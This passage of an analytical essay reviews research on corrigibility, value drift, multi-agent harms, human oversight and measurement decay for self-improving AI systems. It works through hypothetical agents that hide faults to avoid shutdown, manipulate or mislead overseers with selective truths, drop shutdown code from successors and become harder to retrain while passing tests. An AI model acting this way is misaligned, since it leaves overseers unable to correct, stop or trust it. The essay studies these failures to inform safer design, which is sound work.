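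Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The council would still have to decide whether to give a vote to children and to people in the next town, who also use the buses. The objection is correct, but defining a fair process may be easier than finding the right values, since people with opposed values can agree that each of them should be heard.

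A fair process may not produce a consistent standard, however. Großmann cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results from the theory of voting to show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. A well-known voting paradox shows how this could affect a gate. Suppose three residents rank three timetables as follows:

| Resident | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
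| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cem | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A gate that accepts any change a majority prefers would replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, returning the town to where it began. The council needs a further rule to stop the cycle, such as a limit on how often the timetable may change, and that rule will favour someone.

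### Values that AI systems change

A rule that refers to people's values has another weakness, because a system can satisfy it by changing those values. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the way AI systems' actions may alter the preferences and values by which people later judge them. Suppose a system may make medical decisions without a doctor only if most patients approve. At first 40 percent approve, so the rule forbids it. After ten years of talking to AI systems every day, 70 percent approve, so the same rule permits it.

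The change isn't necessarily bad. Patients may have revised their values for good reasons, such as learning from experience that the system's decisions are good. But they may also have got used to the system or come under its influence, and the approval figure would be the same. Telling these cases apart requires a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate, which is another value the rule doesn't contain. Tying the rule to the patients' original opinions would remove the incentive to influence them, but it would also ignore anything they had learned.

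### Aligned systems with harmful joint effects

Invariants usually apply to one system at a time, and systems that each behave well can still produce a bad result together. Suppose a town needs half the water in its river. Two farms each use an AI system that must not take so much water that the town runs short. Each system considers only its own plan, calculates that taking 30 percent would leave 70 percent, and goes ahead. Together they leave 40 percent, which is less than the town needs.

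Großmann collects several experiments in which groups of agents behaved worse than their members. In one, by Shen and others, the models had been trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models.

 

Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. In another study, by De Marzo and others, a tendency to conform could drive a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would have taken alone. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The studies are therefore evidence that safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but they don't prove that perfectly aligned agents can form a harmful group. The river example supports that stronger claim, at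 least for agents that check only their own effects.

Harm can also come from volume. Anyone may send an objection to a planning office, and the office can cope because objections take time to write. If each takes an hour, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to write 5,000. AI systems could write 5,000 truthful objections in an afternoon, and the office would stop functioning even though no system had broken a rule against deception.

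Großmann concludes that alignment does not compose, so it has to be established again for each larger group. That holds as a general warning, but some invariants do compose. If a regulator limits each of two farms to 25 percent of a river's water, the town keeps its half however the farms use their quotas. Designers can therefore prefer rules that stay effective when many systems follow them. But they have to know which shared resource to protect, and Großmann warns that many harms of this kind may be hard to foresee.

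### Goal stability and moderated goal evolution

If values may be mistaken, contested or changing, it is not obvious that a system should keep the ones it starts with. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) contrasts two properties that a self-modifying system might preserve: goal stability, in which its top-level goals do not change significantly, and moderated goal evolution, in which they may change, but only gradually.

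Goertzel doubts that designers can secure either property by making part of an advanced system unchangeable. The system will often find ways to use its changeable parts to get around the fixed ones, and it might ask, bribe or negotiate with others to alter the fixed parts for it. Human values are also too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy of them to be a coherent goal. Goertzel would instead give the system "metagoals", goals about how to manage its other goals. These depend on the system's own motivation, so they lack the protection of an outside boundary, and he accepts that they would not provide absolute guarantees.

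The metagoals for stability use the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose each revision under a rule for changing goals reduces the distance between any two sets of goals by at least 20 percent. The theorem then guarantees that repeated revisions settle on a single set of goals. If the first revision moves the goals by 10 units, the next moves them by at most 8, the one after by at most 6.4, and so on, so all the revisions together move them by no more than 50 units.

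With this kind of stability, a system's final goals depend on its revision rule, not on the goals its designers gave it. A system that started with good goals and one that started with terrible goals would end up with the same goals if they used the same rule. Designers who rely on this theorem therefore have to get the rule right, and showing that a rule leads to good values is no easier than showing that the values are good.

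Moderated evolution has a different weakness, which is that it limits how fast goals change but not how far. If each revision may move the goals by 1 unit, 100 revisions in the same direction move them by 100, though no single step looks alarming. Goertzel also describes versions in which the measure of "gradual" evolves along with the goals, so the speed limit itself may loosen. The mathematics is semi-formal, with sketches instead of full proofs. As a practical approach, Goertzel suggests a hybrid in which a system lets its goals evolve when conditions allow and holds them steady when too much is uncertain.

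### Lock-in and drift

Value lock-in makes a value practically impossible to change, which is most dangerous when the value is wrong. Großmann notes that many views about gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago now seem unacceptable. A system that had perfectly preserved those views would still be enforcing them. Drift poses the opposite danger, that a good value disappears through small changes that nobody would have accepted all at once.

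Suppose a value has an 80 percent chance of being right, and a revision process corrects 70 percent of mistaken values but spoils 10 percent of correct ones. Locking the value in leaves the chance at 80 percent. One revision raises it to 86 percent, with 72 points from correct values that survive and 14 from mistaken ones that the process corrects. If the value already has a 98 percent chance of being right, the same revision lowers it to about 90 percent. Repeated revision moves the chance toward 87.5 percent from any starting point.

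On these numbers, designers should lock in only the values they are very sure of and leave the rest open to revision. They should lock in a prohibition on mass killing, but almost certainly not a formula for measuring welfare. It also matters how serious a mistake could be. If a system loses its prohibition on mass killing for a day, restoring it later may not help, whereas a town can recover from a year with a bad timetable.

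The comparison also depends on who does the revising. If revision spoils 20 percent of correct values instead of 10 percent, it lowers the value's chance of being correct from 80 percent to 78 percent, and locking the value in becomes the better choice. An AI system that influences the people who revise its values could easily have that effect. The case for leaving values open is therefore strongest when people can change them, the system cannot, and people form their opinions independently of the system.

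## Whether corrigibility can be made an invariant

People can revise a system's values only if the system lets them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give four minimum conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures when they break, or at least to tell the programmers.
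4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

The fourth condition has the form of an invariant, since it requires each corrigible version to produce only corrigible successors. To use it in a self-improvement loop, designers need either an agent with a reason to meet the condition or a gate that can check whether a proposed version meets it.

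### Obedience, off switches and good outcomes

An obedient system does what people tell it to do, whereas a corrigible system can refuse a task, such as writing a computer virus, as long as it does not resist when authorised people retrain it or turn it off. An obedient system can also fail to be corrigible. If its shutdown button breaks and nobody has ordered it to report faults, it may follow every order and still leave people without a working button.

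A working off switch does not make a system corrigible either, because the system can leave the switch alone and persuade its operators never to use it. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The problem arises with agents capable enough to consider disabling the button, manipulating people or building successors without one.

Corrigibility also differs from alignment. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. In one of the proof's two examples, an assistant always asks before acting, and the person in charge approves everything. The assistant takes an action worth −2 to people when shutting down would have been worth −1, so it is fully corrigible but produces the worse result. In the other, an assistant disables its off switch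 without asking and then does something useful. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer who shuts the system down whenever the available evidence favours doing so.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid correction

A rational agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, just as it has a reason to preserve its goal. Suppose the library robot can shelve 100 books tomorrow, but there is a 30 percent chance that its programmers will notice a fault and shut it down first. If it leaves the fault visible, it expects to shelve 70 books. Hiding the fault would take the time it needs to shelve 10 books, but would lower the chance of a shutdown to 5 percent. It would then expect to shelve 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 books, so it hides the fault, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its programmers.

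The designers could reward the robot for shutting down. If it receives c points when someone presses the button, leaving the fault visible is worth 70 + 0.3c and hiding it is worth 85.5 + 0.05c. Leaving it visible is therefore better once c exceeds 62. But a large reward gives the robot a reason to provoke a shutdown. Suppose it could give up 10 books, as before, to behave so alarmingly that the programmers would press the button with 90 percent probability. Doing so is worth 9 + 0.9c, which makes it the best of the three options once c exceeds about 102.

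Soares and colleagues prove both effects in general. They also note that the less the robot gives up by manipulating, the more exactly the designers have to set the reward. If each trick means shelving only one fewer book, the safe range shrinks from 62–102 to about 96–100. The range also moves whenever the number of books the robot can expect to shelve changes. If a delivery lets it shelve 500 books, a reward of 100 no longer makes up for being shut down.

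### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is for the agent not to want to cause or prevent the switch being pressed, and to want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is U_N, its ordinary goal, if nobody presses the button. If someone does, its utility is U_S + f(a). U_S rewards a proper shutdown, and f(a) is a correction that depends on the action a that the agent took beforehand:

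f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E means expected value. The correction cancels what the agent expects from U_S and replaces it with what it would have expected without a press. Every action is therefore worth E[U_N | no press, a], however likely a press is. The robot leaves the fault visible because that is worth 100, while hiding it is worth 90. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f(a) is fixed and its remaining choices affect only U_S.

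The method does not make the agent preserve its switch, though. Suppose the robot is writing software for a conveyor belt. Making the belt stop when someone presses the button takes extra time, which means one fewer book. Without this feature the belt would keep running after a shutdown, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. The robot still leaves the feature out, because its correction rises to 1,100. This offsets the −1,000 and leaves a total of 100, compared with 99 if it includes the feature. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up anything, however small, to keep its successors responsive to shutdown. In a self-improvement loop that used this utility to choose between versions, a version without shutdown code could win by a single point.

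The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "no press" occurs only with heads, and the formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that could not reach its button might do damage after bad news so that people would press the button.

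Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might repair this second fault. The problem with successors looks harder to them, because an agent that keeps its successors corrigible has to give up some of its ordinary goal, and someone must decide how much. Without a limit, the agent might spend all its resources checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down should involve. An agent halfway through a construction project could endanger people if it stopped all its machinery at once, but dismantling the building safely might keep the agent running for days.

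### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi gives the agent separate objectives and weights them so that safety always outweighs the task. The basic setting is a one-round game in which the assistant may act at once (which disables its off switch), wait for a person's approval, or shut itself off. It may also send the person a message. The example weights in the last column meet the theorem's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any impact penalty is at least 0.5.

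| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Negative if the expected chance of a working switch changes | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | Negative if the prospects for a chosen set of other goals change | 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

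With these weights, waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if the assistant lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at the task. Acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The best policy therefore always waits, whatever the reward for the task. Similar comparisons show that it never lies and that it minimizes its impact. The theorem proves that the assistant will ask for approval, but it assumes that the assistant cannot ignore the answer, because the rules of the game make the answer binding.

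The assistant can still choose which truths to tell. It picks the true, low-impact message with the highest expected task score, given how the person is likely to respond. It might say that an update will halve the cost of a server and leave out that the update also deletes the audit logs. Whether the impact score rules this out depends on which goals the designers include in it. The construction therefore prevents lying more reliably than manipulation.

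Nayebi presents the separate objectives as a way around the impossibility result that no single reward can secure corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. But the five weighted scores also add up to a single number. The one-round game avoids this result partly because it leaves out one of the troublesome actions, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a larger constant.

### Many rounds and many successors

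A second theorem covers games with many rounds, in which the agent can create other agents. It allows for small errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. Under its conditions, the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

One condition is that the agent care very little about the future. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for deference in each round it waits and nothing after a shutdown. An unapproved act changes its deference score for that round from +10 to −10, a loss of 20 points. If that act prevents a shutdown and allows ten more rounds of waiting, an agent that discounts each further round by only 10 percent values those rounds at about 59 points. That is more than the 20 points it loses, so it would disobey once to keep earning points for deference.

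The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Together with the required order of the weights, this implies a discount factor below 1/11, so a reward in the next round counts for less than one-eleventh of the same reward now. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the top weight cannot satisfy the condition for discount factors of 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the size of rewards in those cases. With a factor below 1/11, the bound on failure is also more than 160,000 times as large in the sixth round as in the first, so the learned objectives would have to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to mean much over a long task.

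The theorem includes inheritance of the five objectives in its definition of creating an agent, so it does not prove that successors will be corrigible. A gate could enforce part of this inheritance by checking that the files containing the objectives are identical, as the Infinity Machine's gate did with its kernel. However, identical files do not ensure that the successor plans equally well or gives the objectives the same role in its decisions, so someone would have to establish the error limits again for each version.

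No program can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Any automatic gate that has to judge arbitrary programs faces the same kind of obstacle, and limiting the check to a fixed time helps in both cases. Nayebi proposes checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps, comparable to the thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) in current safety evaluations, and argues that a randomised procedure can do this efficiently. The check does not cover an agent that first misbehaves after the last step checked. Sampling can also miss rare failures, since an agent that misbehaves in one run in a million would pass a thousand test runs 99.9 percent of the time.

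### Does imperfect corrigibility correct itself?

A commenter on Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, objects to the strict priorities. An agent that maximises expected scores in strict order will consider the second objective only when its options tie on the first. If it is even slightly uncertain how its actions affect the first objective, exact ties almost never occur, so it never works on the task. Nayebi replies that the safety objectives are tests of a single step, and that an agent can be sure whether it is waiting. The commenter accepts this but points out that someone still has to build an AI system that is short-sighted in the right way. That problem seems to remain open, since the short-sightedness in the multi-round theorem comes from the discount factor, with no account of how training would produce it.

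Ten years earlier, Soares and colleagues had raised the deeper worry that an agent with a reason to deceive people will respond to a penalty for deception by looking for ways to mislead that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's weights remove the reason to lie, but only as far as the truthfulness score detects lies. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of accurate scores and good data coverage, but agents exploit scorers so often that "ordinary" understates the difficulty.

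Designers might not need perfect corrigibility scores if partial corrigibility tends to correct itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that it does, because a corrigible enough agent will help people find and fix its remaining faults. Suppose an assistant fails to report broken safety equipment at weekends. If it answers honestly when its operators ask about the gap on Monday and accepts retraining, the fault disappears.

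The robot that leaves shutdown code out of its conveyor belt is a counterexample to the general claim. It shuts down on request and does not hide its faults, yet its successors become less corrigible whenever that saves a book. The disagreement is largely about whether a fault interferes with the means of finding it. An assistant that forgets weekend reports can still tell people about the problem, but one that has learned to reassure people will also reassure them about this fault. Nayebi calls corrigibility a "basin-like" target, but the theorems do not settle the dispute, because they limit how often an agent with small errors will fail without showing that the errors shrink from one version to the next.

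### The gain from fewer overrides

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that many agents would gain from making human override less likely, even if they never wanted to harm anyone. Suppose an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, people override it with probability v, and an override reduces that by L units on average. It then expects to achieve 100 − vL units. If L is 50, lowering v from 20 percent to 5 percent would raise this from 90 units to 97.5.

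The claim covers goals that do not, by definition, require people to exist and live well, such as proving theorems, and goals that only approximate human welfare, such as counting smiles. It assumes that the agent needs to keep running to reach its goal and regards that goal as settled. In Clark's sense, a settled goal is one where the agent expects no benefit from being overridden, either as information about the goal or as a correction of its mistakes. Clark concedes that under these conditions the claim is almost true by definition.

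An agent that would gain from fewer overrides may still not act to reduce them. It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove them. Suppose a campaign of influence uses up 1 unit and has a 40 percent chance of securing the gain of 7.5, which is worth 3 units on average. If it also has a 5 percent chance of provoking a harsher override that would make the agent lose a further 50 units, that risk takes away 2.5 units on average. The agent would end up half a unit worse off, so it complies. If the chance of provoking an override falls to 1 percent, the agent gains 1.5 units on average from the campaign. Removing humanity is usually a much worse option for the agent, because people supply its electricity, hardware and maintenance.

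Clark's main contribution concerns goals that do require human welfare. Such a goal rules out destroying humanity, but it may still permit manipulating the few people who can override the agent. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a loss only to the people manipulated, that loss is tiny in a large population. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, the loss deters the agent only if the share of people who can override it is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would recover. If manipulation would raise the agent's success by 1 percent in a world of 8 billion people, at least 80 million of them would need to be able to override the agent to deter it. The exact threshold depends on a ratio that Clark assumes to be one, but the example shows that averaging welfare across a population gives a small group of overseers little protection.

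Several kinds of agents and goals escape the argument:

- An agent that is uncertain about its goal can learn from an override what people want.
- An agent that is certain of its goal may still value overseers who catch its mistakes. If it makes a mistake costing 50 units 10 percent of the time, and overseers prevent 80 percent of these, oversight gains it 4 units on average. Needless overrides that cost 50 units and occur 2 percent of the time would take away only 1.
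- An agent with incomplete preferences, which neither prefers one outcome to another nor considers them equally good, may have no single scale on which fewer overrides count as a gain. Clark notes that a leading proposal for the shutdown problem, by Elliott Thornley, works in this way.
- A goal that values people's informed control over the system, or treats manipulation as forbidden and not merely costly, rules out the gain. So does a theory of welfare that counts the loss of control as a loss to everyone the system affects.

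These exceptions are broad, and nobody knows how many trained systems have settled goals in Clark's sense. The exceptions are useful to designers because they suggest that an agent should keep expecting to learn something from its overseers. But a self-improvement loop that makes a system more reliable also leaves fewer mistakes for overseers to catch. In the example above, once the rate of serious mistakes falls below 2.5 percent, the agent loses more from oversight than it gains.

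A fall in overrides is also hard to interpret. Clark calls it trust if people have an accurate view of the system and decide to interfere less, and capture if the system has degraded their information or their ability to act together. If operators stopped a system 20 times last year and 5 times this year, the system may have improved, or it may have learned which details to leave out of its reports.

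### Passing tests while becoming harder to retrain

A system can also become harder to correct without influencing anyone. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human feedback after any sequence of permitted changes. They argue that safety tests should measure teachability as well as current behaviour.

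They describe three ways to lose teachability. A system may discard internal distinctions, such as the difference between persuading and deceiving, that do not help with its tasks but that it would need to understand a correction. Its learning rule may give less weight to corrections. Or its procedure for accepting changes may start to reject those that would make it easier to steer.

The learning rule gives the simplest example. Suppose a system learns from task rewards and human corrections, and five successive modifications each halve the weight on corrections because corrections slow its progress. If the effect of a correction is proportional to its weight, a lesson that once took 100 examples now takes 3,200. The system may still behave well on every test, because nobody has yet needed to teach it anything new. A gate that rewards only task performance could select these modifications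 without the system intending to become harder to correct.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on artificial classification data. One learner stopped when its training updates reached a fixed total size, and the other continued to more than twice that total. Both then received the same limited correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of updates | 2.40 | 5.76 |
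| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy after correction, on held-out correction data | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Gain from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the parameters | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

The two learners had almost the same accuracy before the correction. The learner that continued training gained about 12 percent less from the correction, and 23 percent less per unit of change. However, these differences are much smaller than the reported spreads, and the correction achieved very little for either learner. If the gain refers to accuracy, most of the difference in accuracy after the correction already existed before it. Neither learner modified its own learning rule, and they differed only in how long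 they trained. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy example, not as evidence about advanced systems. The results are compatible with their mechanism but are only a weak test of it.

The tests they propose are more useful than the experiment. Developers could give a copy of each new version a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including in situations the corrections did not mention. They could also check whether the copy can unlearn a chosen habit within fixed limits on examples and computing time. The gate would reject any modification that pushed the result below a set minimum, much as the Two-Gate rule limits capacity. That minimum should be set relative to the original version's score. If each version only had to keep 98 percent of its predecessor's score, 50 modifications could reduce the score to 36 percent of the original.

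Wang and colleagues accept that keeping a system teachable may reduce its performance somewhat. They suggest reserving part of the model for corrections, so ordinary training cannot use it up, and putting the gate outside the system's reach. A teachable system is not necessarily safe, since anyone who gains access to the training process can teach it bad habits just as easily.

### What a gate can hold fixed

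Designers can prevent the self-improvement loop from changing the system's shutdown mechanism, the list of people who may stop or retrain it, or a test of how well it responds to retraining. For every proposed version, a gate can shut down a test copy, reject any edit to the access list, and count the retraining examples needed to remove a harmless habit.

Two versions could get identical results on these checks and still differ in how they treat the people who have access. After a failed experiment, one version might tell the operators that it had exceeded its permissions, while the other described the failure as a routine network error. Both would stop if someone pressed the button, but the operators would be less likely to press it after the second report. Developers can get evidence about a version's disposition by setting up such situations, but that evidence is weaker than a check of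 the switch, because the version may behave differently in situations nobody thought to test or when it can tell it is being tested.

Even a perfect test of disposition would not resolve the conflict between preventing drift and keeping values correctable. The gate would have to accept changes to the system's values from authorised people, even when it would reject the same changes from the self-improvement loop. A system with influence over those people could then change its own values through them, without altering the gate.

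The same conflict applies to corrigibility itself. If designers make its definition permanent, nobody can repair a mistake in it, such as an access list that still names a company's old managers after its sale. If they allow changes, someone with access could remove corrigibility, perhaps because the system has convinced them that it gets in the way. Designers could instead fix the procedure for changing the definition, for example by having two independent organisations approve each change after a waiting period. This would make it harder for the system to remove corrigibility by manipulating one operator, but both organisations would still have to understand what they were approving.

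## Why human oversight may remain necessary

A waiting period and two independent approvals make sense only if a system's rules will need to change after it starts running, and if people should be the ones to change them. There is a case for both claims even if the system is honest and well built.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. An invariant constrains only what it states.
2. Its designers wrote it before they knew what the system would later be able to do, or in what circumstances.
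3. Whether to revise it depends on what people want and what they may legitimately decide.
4. Neither the metric nor the system can authorise the revision.
5. People outside the loop must therefore be able to revise it.

Suppose a hospital uses a self-improving system to plan its staff rota. An invariant forbids the system from sharing personal records outside the hospital, and the system's metric is the number of operations per week. Three years later, the system can infer from changes in shift requests which nurses are pregnant, and it plans around their leave before they have told anyone. No record has left the hospital and the metric has gone up, but many of the nurses would object.

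A broader rule, such as "respect privacy", could answer the first premise because it seems to cover the inference. But to apply that rule, the gate has to rely on an evaluator that uses some narrower definition of privacy to decide whether this inference violates it. A rule tied to current law does better, but it leads to the same conclusion because it depends on legislators, who are people outside the loop.

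The second premise is false for some systems, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Lean's rules of proof don't go out of date as provers improve, and a loop that spends a week speeding up a sorting routine is unlikely to run into new circumstances that matter. For other systems, designers could add a rule that halts the loop whenever conditions differ from those they tested. That helps if a program can detect the difference, which the old tests in the permission experiments could not, and someone still has to decide whether to restart the loop.

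The third premise applies only to revisions of purpose, because many other revisions have a right answer. The reversed scale in the sorting-network task, for example, was a mistake that a better checker could have found without anyone voting on it. Whether the hospital's inferences are accurate is also a factual question, but whether the hospital may make them is not. A believer in objective moral truth might reply that the second question has a right answer too, and that a very capable system could find it before people do. Gabriel's point about imposing a true theory on people who reject it would still apply.

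The fourth premise has to allow for delegation. Legislatures let agencies write detailed regulations, and the hospital's board could let the system revise its own rules within limits. The system might even predict how the board would vote, and the board might accept 95 percent accuracy, or about two wrong decisions in 40. But the system's authority would still come from the board, and the arrangement is consistent with the conclusion as long as the board can end it. If the board can't, it has made a decision that nobody can revise, under the same ignorance of the future that the second premise describes.

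The conclusion is about who may decide, not how well they will decide. The board could misunderstand the system or let it persuade them to adopt a worse rule. If revisions make correct values worse often enough, locking the values in can be the better choice, as the earlier comparison showed. The argument therefore supports giving people the power to revise a standard, but it doesn't support using that power often.

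### Whether the outside check has to be human

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement". Chai compares training from human feedback to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police have to supervise every transaction. Chai instead proposes a system whose internal structure penalises bad behaviour. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing resources. If the system invents a plausible answer, the knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules that produced the answer are penalised in later rounds.

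In this design, people act at three levels. They rarely change which modules exist, occasionally adjust how strongly the modules restrain each other, and continuously watch the overall balance. If the rules module's share of resources fell almost to zero, for example, they would take that as a warning. Chai argues that people cannot entirely hand over any of these levels, and that a system without human oversight eventually drifts beyond its original design.

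Chai supports the claim of permanence mainly by analogy, arguing that a system cannot learn which modules it should have, just as nobody can learn the number of players in a game by playing it. The analogy is weak in parts, because a system that edits its own code can add a component, run the result and compare scores. A better reason is that the competition may settle into a stable but useless state, such as bland answers that put no module at a disadvantage, and nothing inside the system would then make it change. That is a reason for an outside check, though not necessarily a human one, and Chai's point that designers have biases and blind spots applies to human monitors as well. Chai also concedes that the framework cannot determine which values to build in, which supports a lasting role for people better than the argument about drift does.

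A rival view is that the check must be independent but need not be human. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish a system that needs little human labour from one that has lost contact with outside evidence. A scientific agent could keep that contact by running experiments with hardly any human help, since a failed experiment can correct a theory. Human involvement doesn't guarantee contact, because a large collection of human writing may add nothing that the model doesn't already contain. Their criterion is whether the system keeps channels through which its current model can be proved wrong.

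This seems right for questions of fact, although Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator may itself have to improve and that in open-ended science the learner has to help design the tests. It is harder to apply to the hospital, because no experiment on shift patterns could prove that the privacy rule is too narrow. The relevant evidence is what nurses and patients think once they understand what the system does, so the independent channel has to include people for questions of purpose. A program could collect their views, but someone with authority would still have to act on them.

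Harris gives a reason to rely on human judgment as little as possible. In his model, selecting programs for apparent usefulness also selects for deception, and objective criteria would remove that pressure. But people still have to choose the criteria, even completely objective ones, and they may choose badly.

How much this should worry designers depends on how they use human judgment. If a person scores every version, the loop has thousands of opportunities to select for whatever impresses that person. Reviewing the criterion once a year creates far fewer, and no version gains resources directly by making a good impression. Some pressure remains, because versions that persuade the reviewer to adopt a criterion that favours them will spread. Designers can therefore accept most of what Zenil and Harris recommend for running the loop day to day, replacing human scores with experiments and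 objective tests, and still need people when the criterion itself is in question.

### A person in the gate

The theorems on automatic gates don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". The lesson is that grounding decisions outside the loop might provide the guarantees that automation can't. But being exempt from an impossibility theorem is very weak evidence that a gate is reliable, since a gate whose reviewer approves everything is also exempt.

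The exemption can also disappear in practice. A reviewer who always follows an automatic checker's recommendation accepts exactly what the checker accepts, so any candidate that defeats the checker also defeats the reviewer. More generally, if some program could predict all of a reviewer's verdicts, the theorem would apply to that program and therefore to the verdicts. Nobody knows whether people are this predictable, but nobody has shown that they can judge arbitrary programs either, and most possible programs are too long for anyone to read.

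A person who knows what the system is for can notice a faulty test, such as the reversed scale in the sorting-network task. This modest advantage is useful only if the person is paying attention and still understands the work.

### How oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on several decades of automation research to argue that overseeing AI agents may weaken the abilities that oversight requires. One cause is that the person supervising an agent is often also its user and has work to finish. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and after a while the user stops reading the requests closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them.

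People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. According to a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who relies on the tests adds no independent check, since the gate has already run them.

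Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request needs almost seven hours. If this reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful requests, one gets through about every five days. A tired reviewer who spends five seconds on each request finishes in 17 minutes. If that reviewer catches only 10 percent, nearly two get through every day, but the log shows the same thing in both cases, that a person approved every action.

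The longer-term problem is loss of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. People who learn a task with AI help from the start may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, since developers use human feedback to train later systems. Careless approvals could teach those systems that careless work is acceptable.

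The research that Mitchell and colleagues review varies in strength. Much of it concerns people using chatbots, coding agents or older automated systems, and some of it is preliminary, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A specialist team that audits a laboratory's models full time might do considerably better than the people in these studies. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures such as interfaces that slow people down at important moments, training to recognise fatigue, rotation of reviewers and regular practice of the underlying skills. These would make each review better but also more expensive, which is a reason to ask people for fewer reviews.

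### Measures with an expiry date

Even attentive overseers can watch the wrong thing. In 2015, American regulators learned that Volkswagen had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. The cars passed, but the results no longer indicated how much they polluted on the road. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco use this case to argue that institutions that oversee AI must keep checking whether their own measures still work.

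When a benchmark wears out, they want overseers to replace it with a harder one and also ask why the old one had seemed adequate, a practice that the management theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning. They list several warning signs: scores suddenly reach the maximum, the best systems become hard to tell apart, scores rise without better results in the real world, or test material turns up in training data. To notice such signs, overseers need evidence from systems in use. But a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

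Gasser and colleagues recommend using evaluators with different incentives and several measures that aren't merged into one score. They also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone confirms that it still works. In the hospital, "operations per week" might lapse after a year unless a panel of clinicians, patients and outside statisticians agreed that it was still associated with better care. The clause also has to specify what happens if the panel can't agree. If the loop continues with the old measure, the clause achieves nothing, but if the loop stops, the hospital has a strong reason to renew the measure without looking at it closely.

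The proposal's premise that every metric decays under enough pressure is too strong, because Lean's proof checking does not. But the choice of theorems can become outdated, because it reflects what people care about. A sunset clause is therefore most useful for the parts of a standard that express a purpose or rely on a proxy.

### What AI agents can do in alignment research

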